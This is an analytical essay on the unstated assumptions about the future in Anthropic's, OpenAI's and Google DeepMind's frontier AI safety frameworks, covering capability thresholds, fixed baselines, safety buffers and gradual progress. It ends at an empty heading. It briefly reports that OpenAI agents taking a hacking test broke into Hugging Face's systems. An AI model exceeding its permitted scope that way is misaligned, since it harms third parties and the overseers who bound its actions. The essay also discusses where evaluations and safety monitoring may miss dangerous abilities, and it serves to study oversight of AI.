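# Hidden assumptions about the future in the safety frameworks of frontier AI developers

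## What safety frameworks are and how they work

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy written by a developer of the most capable ("frontier") AI models. It describes which future abilities of the developer's models would be dangerous and what the developer will do once a model has one of them. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Safety Framework of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Each is about twenty pages long. The companies wrote them voluntarily, but California and the European Union have since begun to write similar requirements into law.

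These policies deal only with the worst outcomes. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) addresses catastrophic risk and gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. Other policies cover fraud, bias and everyday misuse.

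Safety frameworks are built around if-then commitments, which are promises of the form "if a model can do X, we will have Y in place". A developer can make such a promise without knowing when X will arrive, or whether it ever will. A large part of the appeal is that people who disagree sharply about the future of AI can accept the same commitment. Developers can also put off most of the burden until the ability appears.

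### From a dangerous ability to a decision

OpenAI's framework centres on a table with a row for each kind of ability the company tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. The biological row illustrates the whole procedure.

A safety framework begins with a threat model, an account of who might use a model, what they might do with it, and how that would harm people. In biology, the main worry is that terrorists without state backing will make a known biological agent, using a model to learn how. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria: it has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Nuclear weapons don't currently qualify, partly because fully studying their development requires access to classified information. OpenAI lists them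 separately for further research.

The company then defines how much ability is too much by setting a capability threshold, a description in words of something a model could do or help a person do. In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the field. "Counterfactual" means help beyond what the same people could have found anyway, and OpenAI compares against the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released.

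The Critical threshold is much higher, and a model can meet it in either of two ways. It could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, comparable to those in the most serious class used by the US Centers for Disease Control, which includes anthrax and smallpox. Or it could, once connected to laboratory equipment, carry out the full engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human involvement. OpenAI associates High with more frequent attacks of a familiar kind and Critical with a new kind of threat that could kill millions. In the other rows, too, High abilities increase existing risks, while Critical abilities create risks with no clear precedent.

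Developers then have to test whether a particular model has reached a threshold. OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release, as well as AI agents it uses only in-house if they go substantially beyond earlier systems. Developers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so the tests measure proxies. OpenAI's biological questions cover five stages of making a weapon (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release), including how to fix a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong. The company runs automated tests first and decides in advance which score will suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. It can then run slower studies, such as work in a real laboratory or an assessment by outside experts.

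The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker may find a way around refusals. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, since people keep finding better ways to draw abilities out of a model after its release. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds an alert threshold, a warning level that Google sets low enough to flag a model that might become dangerous before the next full assessment. The gap between the warning level and the dangerous one is called the safety buffer.

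A model that reaches High in biology needs safeguards, a word that covers any measure meant to lower the risk from a model. OpenAI wants two sorts. Security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief who copied them could run the model with its protections stripped out. Safeguards against misuse have to be ready before external deployment, which means making the model available to users outside the company. OpenAI can defend these on several grounds:

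- The model refuses dangerous requests, and goes on refusing when users try "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round its refusals.
- Monitoring catches and stops abusers before they have done an unacceptable amount of harm.
- Only people whom the company has reason to trust can use the model.

Staff must propose a way to check each claim, such as counting how often hired attackers succeed or timing how long it takes to patch a new jailbreak.

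The Critical row has much less detail. When OpenAI wrote the table, it had not worked out what adequate protection at that level would look like, so the row requires the company to halt further development until it has. The Critical level also requires safeguards earlier, while the company is still building the model, whether or not it ever means to release it.

The last step is a human decision. At OpenAI, test results and planned safeguards go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel from across the company, which can ask for more testing, recommend release or recommend stronger protections first. The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, appoints the panel's members, makes the final decision and can act without the panel, though the board can reverse the decision. A test score doesn't determine the outcome by itself, since OpenAI describes the finding that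 a model has crossed a threshold as a "holistic judgment". In practice, capability thresholds work more as prompts for discussion than as automatic triggers.

Other developers have similar arrangements. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. If their case relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models pose anyway, they need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Google leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function", which it does not identify.

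### Three vocabularies

The three developers follow much the same procedure in different words.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the levels | AI Safety Levels, such as ASL-3 | High and Critical | Tracked and Critical Capability Levels |
| What a level describes | Protections already in use; separate "capability thresholds" describe abilities | What a model can do | What a model can do |
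| Dangers covered | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; misaligned models in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated research and misalignment |
| What follows | The company's own plan, beside a more ambitious recommendation for the whole industry | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well | Tracked: a review of the remaining risk. Critical: the same review plus a safety case |

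A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

OpenAI and Google use the word "Critical" differently, which can mislead anyone comparing their frameworks. It is the higher of OpenAI's two levels but the main level in Google's framework. Google's Critical level for biology, where a model helps people with low to medium resources do harm on a severe scale, is closer to OpenAI's High. Google added its lower Tracked levels in April 2026 for risks that are significant but not severe.

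Anthropic's term has changed meaning the most. In 2023 an AI Safety Level (ASL), named after the biosafety levels of laboratories, meant both a class of models and the protections they needed. Anthropic narrowed it to the protections in October 2024. Since February 2026 the company has used it only for protections that it already maintains, because it found a specific list of controls for future models "overly rigid". In practice this leaves ASL-3, which includes classifiers (small models that screen the main model's inputs and outputs), access rules for trusted users, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security for the weights. For models that need more than ASL-3, Anthropic thinks a developer should make a strong argument that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely, but it largely leaves the method open.

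All three frameworks cover biological weapons and automated research, but they differ on other dangers. Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks, and only Google sets a threshold for manipulation, which it labels exploratory. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework in 2025, saying it did not fit the criteria.

The developers also use different baselines to judge how much help a model provides. OpenAI compares the model with the tools of 2021, Google with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, in the case of novel weapons, with the best models of 2023. A fixed baseline stops a company from reasoning that its new model adds nothing to what last year's could do. However, OpenAI and Google both allow themselves, elsewhere in their frameworks, to consider what rival models already offer.

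### How the frameworks developed

Anthropic published the first version of its policy on 19 September 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December, and Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul co-hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom, sixteen companies, including all three developers, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

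Only a few laboratories had safety frameworks before the Seoul summit, which made them an industry norm. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had theirs by the Paris summit. The companies read one another's drafts closely. OpenAI says that Meta's framework informed its own five criteria, and that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. This borrowing probably helps explain why the same beliefs about the future appear across the industry.

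Anthropic has revised its policy most often. Anthropic (2026) publicly lists nine versions, five of them from 2026, with a short reason for each change. The latest, version 3.4, has been in force since 8 July 2026. Many of the revisions are small, but the large ones have replaced fixed rules with judgement. In October 2024 the company stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy to separate what it will do on its own from what it recommends to the whole industry, because it no longer thought it could promise the latter while competitors pressed ahead.

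Google's current framework, version 3.1 from 17 April 2026, is loose in the same way. Google may wait until a model reaches the level in question before deciding which protections to use, because it cannot always anticipate what will be appropriate.

OpenAI's framework is still version 2, dated 15 April 2025, but the company now plans to change it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model then in development. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it promised to "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards across training as well as deployment. The promise followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents, while taking a test of hacking skill, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI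 models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, called the plan a rewrite, which is a stronger word than OpenAI used.

OpenAI does not seem to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by early December. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published on 18 November, covers safeguards in research, internal use and release, but does not appear to replace the framework. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how its practices line up with the law, does not appear to replace it either. The company said then that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation".

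The delay matters because OpenAI had written in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. In the meantime, on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity and that the model's safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI had first delayed parts of the work and added substantial protections, which it described publicly. But the framework still sets a standard of protection only for High, and OpenAI had not published a rule beforehand setting out whatever standard it applied to Astra.

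### Why these policies contain a picture of the future

An if-then rule doesn't require a developer to predict when a model will gain a dangerous ability, but it still depends on most of the other predictions a forecast would contain. OpenAI's rule for High abilities in biology protects people only if tests detect the ability before a terrorist can use it, OpenAI then has time to build protections, and the danger doesn't begin until outsiders get access. Any rule for a model that does not exist yet relies on assumptions like these. Five matter most in the three frameworks. Developers assume that abilities grow gradually enough for tests to catch them in time. They treat automated research, in which AI systems do the work of the people who improve AI systems, as the turning point after which other dangers could arrive very quickly. They expect to have time to prepare between the warning and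 the danger. For most kinds of misuse, they put the main check at release, which assumes that little could go wrong earlier. And they expect rivals to keep going, which limits what any one company thinks it can usefully promise.

The frameworks also treat harm as a sudden event, such as an epidemic or an attack on critical computer systems. This is clearest in OpenAI's criteria, which would exclude from the table any harm that built up over years and that society could still remedy, however many people it hurt.

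## How to tell what a framework assumes

Developers argue for some of their claims about the future and assert others in a single sentence. They leave some out of the text altogether, even though their rules would fail without them. A reader can check an argument, but has to go looking for an assumption that nobody wrote down. Three grades keep these cases apart:

- A claim stated and argued is one for which the developer gives a reason, in the framework or in a companion document. Anthropic claims that the world could end up less safe if one careful developer paused while others carried on. Its reason is that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, while the careful one lost its ability to do safety research. That may be a bad reason, but there is something to assess.
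- A claim stated without argument appears in the text with no reason attached. OpenAI opens its framework with the belief that "a limited number of AI capabilities" could pose new risks of severe harm. It then explains how it picks them, but not why the list should be short.
- A presupposition is a claim that must be true for a rule to do its job, whether or not the document states it.

A presupposition can also belong to one of the other grades, since a developer may notice it and defend it. For example, OpenAI states its "limited number" assumption. This is a presupposition because a table with three rows protects people only if few serious dangers fall outside it.

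We can test whether a rule presupposes a claim by supposing the claim is false and asking whether the rule would still do its job. A village by a river might have a rule that everyone leaves when the water at the gauge reaches two metres. The rule's job is to get people out alive. If the water then takes ten minutes to reach the first houses, and the villagers need an hour to leave, they could follow the rule perfectly and still drown. The rule therefore presupposes that the river rises slowly enough for everyone to leave. It does not presuppose that a flood will come this decade, because if none comes, nobody has to leave and the rule has not failed.

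Applying the test requires knowing what the rule is for. OpenAI makes this fairly easy because its table pairs each threshold with the harm that the safeguards should prevent. Most failures are partial. If the river only sometimes rises too fast, the villagers' rule still works in the other floods, so it matters how often the claim would be false and how much protection people would lose.

### A worked example: the fixed base year

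OpenAI and Anthropic both judge new models against a world with older technology. OpenAI's baseline is the tools of 2021, without frontier AI, which it uses both to decide whether a danger is "net new" and to measure how much a model helps a novice in biology. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns a well-funded team that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. In a footnote, Anthropic gives a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023 as an example of what "otherwise" means.

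Comparing each model with the tools of a fixed year lets a developer notice danger that builds up in steps that each look harmless. Suppose that 2 in 100 determined novices could make a weapon with the tools of 2021, that each year's model enables another 3 to succeed, and that a developer regards an increase of 5 as dangerous. If the developer compares each model with the one before, no model counts as dangerous, although after five years 17 in 100 novices can make a weapon. The second model would count as dangerous if the developer compared it with the tools of 2021, because the increase would be 6.

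But the fixed year has its own presuppositions. Let S(A, t) be the share of novices who succeed with AI models A and the other tools and conditions of year t. If the novice with the new model also has today's laboratory equipment, as a real attacker would, then OpenAI's comparison is the left-hand side of this equation:

S(new, 2026) − S(none, 2021) = [S(new, 2026) − S(none, 2026)] + [S(none, 2026) − S(none, 2021)]

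The first bracket is what AI adds today. The second is the drift, which is how much the rest of the world has changed since 2021. The comparison measures the effect of AI only if the drift is known or close to zero.

A fixed 2021 baseline can misstate a model's effect if other conditions change. Suppose that 10 in 100 novices could have succeeded in 2021, that better screening of DNA orders has since cut the number to 4, and that a new model brings it back up to 10. Measured against 2021, the model has added nothing, even though it has undone the whole benefit of the screening. Cheaper laboratory equipment would cause the opposite error, and OpenAI would attribute to its model a danger that came from the equipment. Such changes are quite possible. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, points out that controls on DNA synthesis and other materials could make such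 weapons infeasible even for someone with expert advice.

Anthropic's wording avoids the drift because it sets only AI back to an earlier date, while laboratories and DNA suppliers can be those of today. But someone then has to estimate what today's world would be like without the last several years of AI development.

Comparing against a base year was easier when that year was recent. For *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people with at least one university course in biology. It gave half of each group the internet and the other half the internet plus GPT-4, then set everyone five tasks, one for each stage of making a biological weapon. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither increase was statistically significant.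 The people without GPT-4 were a decent stand-in for a world without frontier AI. A control group in late 2026 would be a much worse one, because its members may have learned biology with the help of a chatbot and the web they search is full of text that models wrote. It isn't clear whether to count these influences as part of the baseline or as an effect of AI.

Better automated tests would not solve this, because developers still rely on tests with human participants, and nobody can now recruit people as they were in 2023. Anthropic used both automated and human-run tests to decide whether Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached the threshold for novel weapons, and concluded that it had not. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, points out how much that conclusion depended on the human-run tests.

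The measure also changes meaning as the base year recedes. At first, a comparison with 2021 roughly measures the difference a company's own model would make. Once several developers offer strong models, it measures how far AI as a whole has moved the world since 2021, and every new frontier model will tend to pass. The comparison is still useful as a warning, but it is a poor guide to whether one more release matters. OpenAI has a second, moving baseline for that. If it can confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then admit the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival.

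A developer can also drop calendar years from its baseline. In February 2026 Anthropic defined a dramatic acceleration of AI research partly by comparison with ["2018 – 2024 AI progress"]. The July version instead uses the progress that Anthropic would expect, and the fastest it has observed, without significant help from AI. That baseline can't go out of date, but part of it is an estimate of progress under conditions that nobody will observe again. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

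The fixed base year therefore contains claims of all three grades. In its 2024 study, OpenAI argued for comparing models with existing resources, because a model might reveal dangerous information without making it any easier to get. That supports having a baseline, which in the study was the internet as it then stood, but it doesn't support continuing to use 2021, a year OpenAI states without argument. Anthropic doesn't defend 2023 either. When it revised the threshold in May 2026, it explained only that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". Using a fixed base year also presupposes that the rest of the world has barely changed, or that someone can separate AI's effects from everything else.

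### Were if-then commitments supposed to need no forecast?

A serious objection to looking for hidden forecasts in these documents is that the people who designed them set out to avoid forecasting. The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, helped develop the idea behind them. According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the policies should appeal both to people who want a moratorium on AI development and to people who think it is too early to worry. METR also hoped they would show developers which protections to build first and give the world practice at regulating AI based on tests.

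In February 2026, Anthropic described the original goals of its framework. It wanted its staff to treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model and other companies to adopt similar policies. It also hoped that if a model crossed a threshold, that evidence would help persuade governments and competitors to act. None of these goals depends on knowing when a dangerous model will arrive.

The objection runs as follows:

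1. An if-then commitment tells people what a developer will do if a model gains a certain ability.
2. A person can accept such a commitment without any view on whether or when the ability will appear.
3. People who disagree about the future can therefore accept the same commitment. Those who expect the ability soon also expect important safeguards soon, while those who doubt that it will ever come expect little more than the cost of some tests.
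4. A safety framework is a set of if-then commitments.
5. A safety framework therefore contains no forecast, and a critic who finds one has put it there.

Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea and coined the term "if-then commitments", defends the third step in much these words. (He also discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president.)

The fourth step is not quite true, since the frameworks also contain some ordinary forecasts. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its systems would "soon have the capability to create meaningful risk of severe harm". Companies also use forecasts to plan. Karnofsky claims that if-then commitments help a company by letting it work backwards from them. If it expects the dangerous ability in a certain number of years, it knows how quickly to hire security staff.

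The larger problem is that the conclusion doesn't follow from the first three steps. They show that people can sign a commitment without sharing a forecast, but not that the commitment will protect anyone. The villagers can agree on their rule while disagreeing about the weather, but the rule won't save them if the gauge is broken, the river rises too fast or the real danger is a forest fire. A conditional commitment makes no assumption about whether or when its condition will be met, but it does assume that people can detect the condition, that they will have time to act, and that it is the right condition to watch for.

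The designers openly acknowledged that detection might fail. METR expected its policies to halt development when dangerous abilities appeared "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!", and warned that nobody could be sure of building tests that caught the early signs without constant false alarms. In Karnofsky's ideal experiment for biological weapons, researchers would tell determined people without expertise to make and release a weapon, give only some of them the model, and see who succeeded. No one can run that experiment, so developers rely on easier substitutes. Karnofsky thinks it will probably never be possible to rule out a dangerous ability completely.

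Anthropic later found its thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models had begun to pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous too, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time such studies ended. An if-then rule doesn't cover cases where it is unclear whether the condition has been met. Anthropic sensibly added the safeguards anyway, but by its own account the uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking anyone else to act.

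OpenAI's experience with Astra shows how timing can matter. When OpenAI gave its warning in August 2026, the decisive tests were only a few days old, and the company had reached its conclusion the night before. People had been working with the model under weaker security requirements until OpenAI paused the internal activities that did not yet meet its new ones. OpenAI still acted well before release, so the rule did not obviously fail. But the rule's success depended on nothing going badly wrong inside the company before the test results came in, which a promise about what to do afterwards can't guarantee.

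A list of conditions also reflects what its writers worried about at the time. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, illustrates this by suggesting conditions for a pause that a cautious person might have written in 2020. One is that an AI system shows what looks like deceptive behaviour or pretends to share its developers' aims. The post argues that models have already met or nearly met all of its conditions, and that developers should therefore stop. The exercise is a little unfair, because anyone who writes the list in hindsight can choose conditions that have since come true.

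Karnofsky concedes that today's lists of risks may leave out the ones that turn out to matter most, and that if-then commitments are rather poorly suited to harms that build up gradually. He replies that foresight doesn't have to be perfect, because many different dangers call for the same protections. Good security for a model's weights, for example, would help against threats that nobody has thought of yet. This argument is a fair defence of security, but it is weaker for safeguards that target one danger, such as a filter for questions about pathogens.

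The objection does rule out using a threshold for automated research to infer when or whether a developer expects to reach it. A reader needs an explicit forecast for that.

### How to avoid reading too much into a text

The test can also turn up assumptions that no one relied on. Nothing in OpenAI's framework suggests that the company thinks laboratories have stood still since 2021, even though the framework uses that year as its baseline. Whoever picked the year may have wanted a convenient point before ChatGPT, and may have known that it would become outdated. People often write rules that depend on things they doubt, so a rule can presuppose something that no one who wrote it believed. METR's exclamation mark is hard to read as anything but a sign of such doubt.

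Readers can just as easily mistake a rule's purpose. Anthropic, for example, makes recommendations for the whole industry but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A reader who took these recommendations for promises would wrongly conclude that the company assumes it can hold off well-resourced attackers alone.

A claim can be essential to one rule without being essential to the whole framework, because other parts of the framework may make up for a weak rule. For example, OpenAI reassesses its tests as people find better ways to draw abilities out of a model, and safety buffers leave some room for error.

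A simple procedure prevents most of these mistakes. The analyst quotes the clause so that others can check the wording, states the claim in a sentence that could be true or false, and then looks for an argument for it in the developer's companion documents, such as its announcements, change logs and research posts. If the analyst finds none, the claim counts as unargued. This shows only that the developer has not published a reason where readers would expect to find one, and its staff may still have discussed the matter at length.

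## The assumption that abilities grow gradually and can be measured in time

The village by the river needs more than a gauge. Someone has to read it often enough that the water can't climb from a safe level to a deadly one between two readings, and the gauge mustn't read too low. Safety frameworks depend on much the same conditions. Suppose that a developer raises the alarm when a model comes within a distance B of a dangerous level of ability. The alarm is sure to come in time only if

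B > G + E

Here B is the safety buffer, G is the most the ability can grow before the developer finishes its next round of tests, and E is the amount by which the tests understate what the model can do. A developer who trusts a buffer assumes that G is limited and fairly predictable, and that E is small.

### Where the frameworks rely on it

Google comes closest to writing this condition down. Its alert thresholds must leave a buffer large enough to cover whatever abilities a model gains before the next full assessment, though Google gives no figure for the buffer's size. Google does a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model, and may do another for a later version that is substantially more capable. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the thresholds. It may also move a threshold after an alert if it concludes that the model is still far from the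 dangerous level. That is reasonable when the alert was too sensitive, but the size of the buffer then depends on Google's judgement of how close a model is to that level, and the buffer is supposed to protect against mistakes in that judgement.

OpenAI sets test scores in advance as warning levels, which it calls "indicative thresholds". It runs automated tests often and more rigorous "deep dives" less often, according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from a project that tracks the safety practices of AI companies. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company relies on automation because advances in reasoning had let it improve its models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs", and only automated tests could keep up.

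Under its original policy, Anthropic tested models at every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. It also aimed for a sixfold buffer, meaning that a model should pass only if it would still fall short of the threshold with six times as much effective compute.

### How much warning a buffer gives

To turn these multiples into months, we need a pace of progress. Anthropic gives an illustrative one in a footnote to its April 2026 policy, where it explains what it means by doubled progress. Computation grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At twice that pace it would grow 81-fold, because two ninefold years would fit into one. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, then a k-fold rise takes

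t = 12 × ln k / ln g months

| Growth in effective compute | Time for a fourfold rise (the old test interval) | Time for a sixfold rise (the old buffer) |
|---|---|---|
| 9× a year | 7.6 months | 9.8 months |
| 35× a year | 4.7 months | 6.0 months |
| 81× a year | 3.8 months | 4.9 months |

The middle row uses an estimate that Anthropic published in its 2025 policy for the average pace between 2018 and 2024.

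The interval between tests can use up most of the sixfold buffer. A model that only just passes one test is due for the next after a fourfold rise, and it can then grow by a further factor of only 1.5 before it reaches the threshold. That takes 2.2 months at the ninefold pace and 1.1 months at the 81-fold pace. In 2025 Anthropic aimed to finish its tests and decide how to respond within about a month. If it had combined that schedule with the old buffer, it would have had about five weeks to spare at the slower pace and about three days at the faster one.

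Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers then improve the model further through fine-tuning and better prompting. Anthropic had no good measure of these later gains, so it measured them by time, and six months' worth would trigger new tests even if effective compute had barely changed. Its 35-fold estimate multiplies 4.2 for computation, 2.8 for algorithms and 3 for gains after pretraining. The last factor is an informal guess, and without it a fourfold rise would take 6.7 months instead of 4.7.

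People can also build new tools around a finished model, such as software that lets it run code, check its own work or split a job among several copies. Google tries to test its models with such tools, but it can use only those it has thought of. If an outsider builds a much better one, everyone with access to the model may gain an ability that the developer never tested.

Effective compute is also a single measure of general progress. A developer can't tell from a sixfold buffer how much better a model will get at a specific task, such as finding security flaws. Within that buffer, the ability might barely change, or it might go from useless to excellent.

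### Why Anthropic gave up the number

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024, explaining that the science of testing was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions" about how wide a buffer should be. It instead required informal forecasts of how much better a model would do by the next round of tests.

Anthropic also admitted that its tests in one area had never been designed to establish the buffer. Staff had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. The company thought this posed little risk for the time being because "capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale". This assumes gradual growth, and Anthropic gave no argument for it. The company added that it might need quantitative predictions in the future.

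The same revision lengthened the calendar interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic had found that testing every three months pushed its teams to run tests often instead of improving the tests. In the condition above, the company accepted a larger G in the hope of a smaller E. This may well have been the right choice, since frequent tests are not much use if they miss the danger. But it shows that a developer with limited staff can't simply reduce both at once.

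Better tests did not remove the uncertainty. In February 2026, Anthropic conceded that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its main example was biology, but it was having similar trouble with automated research. Earlier that month, it had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model despite that judgement, as it had promised to do for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

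The April 2026 policy goes further and says that Anthropic cannot yet specify in detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. A company can be right to drop a number it cannot support, but its buffer still needs to be wide enough, and without a number outsiders cannot check whether it is.

### Google DeepMind's case for gradual progress

The fullest defence of the assumption comes from researchers at Google DeepMind. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out a plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence. By this they mean AI that at least matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They describe the Frontier Safety Framework as the way Google puts its strategy against misuse into practice, so their reasons also serve as a defence of the framework.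 The plan rests on five assumptions about how AI will develop:

- **Today's methods will continue to drive progress.** The computation used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024. An outside analysis found that power, chips and data could support a run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's by 2030. Shah and colleagues know of no mature alternative that is improving nearly as fast.
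- **Human ability is not a ceiling.** AI already outperforms the best people at chess, Go and predicting the shapes of proteins, and AI systems are becoming more general. The researchers looked for a principled argument that progress would stop at the human level and did not find one.
- **Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, but 2030 is plausible.** Published forecasts differ by decades. The record of such forecasts is also poor: a review of 95 predictions about AI found that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.
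- **Progress could accelerate once AI automates research.** Some economic models allow runaway growth, although several economists expect much smaller effects. The evidence on whether software research pays back enough to sustain such growth is inconclusive.
- **Progress is approximately continuous.** General abilities improve fairly smoothly and predictably as developers add computation, data and research effort.

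A safety buffer depends on the last of these. However, it concerns inputs and sets no limit on progress per month. If automated research multiplied the effort going into AI by ten, abilities could rise sharply within weeks and still count as continuous. Shah and colleagues accept this, and expect that AI would have to do much of the safety work as well.

Continuity in this sense would have supported Anthropic's old rule, which spaced tests by effective compute. It gives less support to a calendar schedule, such as the one in Anthropic's April 2026 policy, which requires Risk Reports every three to six months. However, Anthropic also promises to update its analysis whenever it releases a significantly more capable model.

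Shah and colleagues also do not rule out sudden improvements, but they think developers can cope with them if they are not too large, too frequent or too general. For example, a model should not go in one step from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably.

Shah and colleagues begin with history. When thousands of people work on a problem, they divide it into many parts, and a breakthrough in one part usually leaves the others as bottlenecks. A broad search for sudden leaps in other technologies found several that each equalled more than a century of earlier progress, but such leaps were rare. Shah and colleagues then turn to evidence from AI, where broad measures of ability have tended to rise smoothly. Of the reasons future systems might behave differently, they take most seriously the idea of a tipping point, such as a level of coherent reasoning that unlocks many abilities at once.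 They reply that other technologies have tipping points too, and large jumps are still rare there.

### Does the argument cover single abilities?

Much of the evidence from AI concerns averages. In one study that Shah and colleagues cite, researchers used smaller models to predict overall scores on broad tests for models trained with ten times the computation, and were off by up to 20 percentage points. Another team predicted average error across 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of the computation. The second result is impressive, but an error of 20 points could use up a whole safety buffer.

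More recent measures also combine many tasks. METR estimated in 2025 that the length of software tasks leading models could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores from many tests into a single index, which has also climbed fairly steadily, though faster since 2024.

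An average can rise smoothly while its parts jump. Shah and colleagues argue that large jumps in overall performance are unlikely because progress on different parts of a problem is not perfectly correlated. That is a good reason to expect steady overall progress, but the thresholds in safety frameworks concern particular abilities. The researchers acknowledge that performance on individual tasks is often unpredictable even when the overall score is predictable.

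Researchers debated this a few years ago as "emergence". In 2022 they reported many abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked. Others replied in 2023 that most of these jumps in ability came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single mistake counts as failure. If a model's chance of getting each step right rises from 90% to 99%, its chance of completing the task rises from about 0.5% to about 60%. Scoring each step separately would show a modest improvement.

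The reply explains why a jump occurs but doesn't make it harmless, because a terrorist needs the whole procedure to work. Shah and colleagues similarly note that people usually care about the complete result, and that choosing a smoother measure after the event may be hindsight. They are more reassured by finding only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to over 90% on a task. The two cases they describe both involved about a tenfold increase in training computation.

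Results on one benchmark in 2026 make this less comforting. In March, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. People could solve all the environments, while leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. At the illustrative pace of ninefold growth a year, effective compute would rise 4.3-fold in those eight months, barely more than one of Anthropic's old test intervals.

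The two scores don't refute approximate continuity. They are eight months apart, and developers released several models in between, so the climb may have been gradual. Solving these puzzles is also not dangerous in itself. But if the test had measured a dangerous ability, with the alarm set at 10% and the danger level at 60%, a developer who tested only in March and November would have seen no alarm in March and a score well past the danger level in November.

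Shah and colleagues make one argument that does apply to single abilities. They say that causing severe harm usually takes a complex plan, so a model that suddenly improves at one part of it will still be limited by its weakness at the others. This is plausible for biological weapons, where an attacker has to succeed at several quite different stages.

The protection weakens as models improve at everything else, though. If a model succeeds 90% of the time at four of a plan's five independent stages and 10% of the time at the fifth, the whole plan works about 7% of the time. If the model's success rate at the fifth stage rises to 90%, the plan works 59% of the time, but the average score across the stages rises only from 74% to 90%. If the model had succeeded 30% of the time at the other four stages, the same improvement would have left the plan working less than 1% of the time. So the argument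 from bottlenecks, which was strongest when models were bad at most things, is weakest for a model with one obstacle left, and that is the model a safety buffer most needs to catch.

### What the tests can miss

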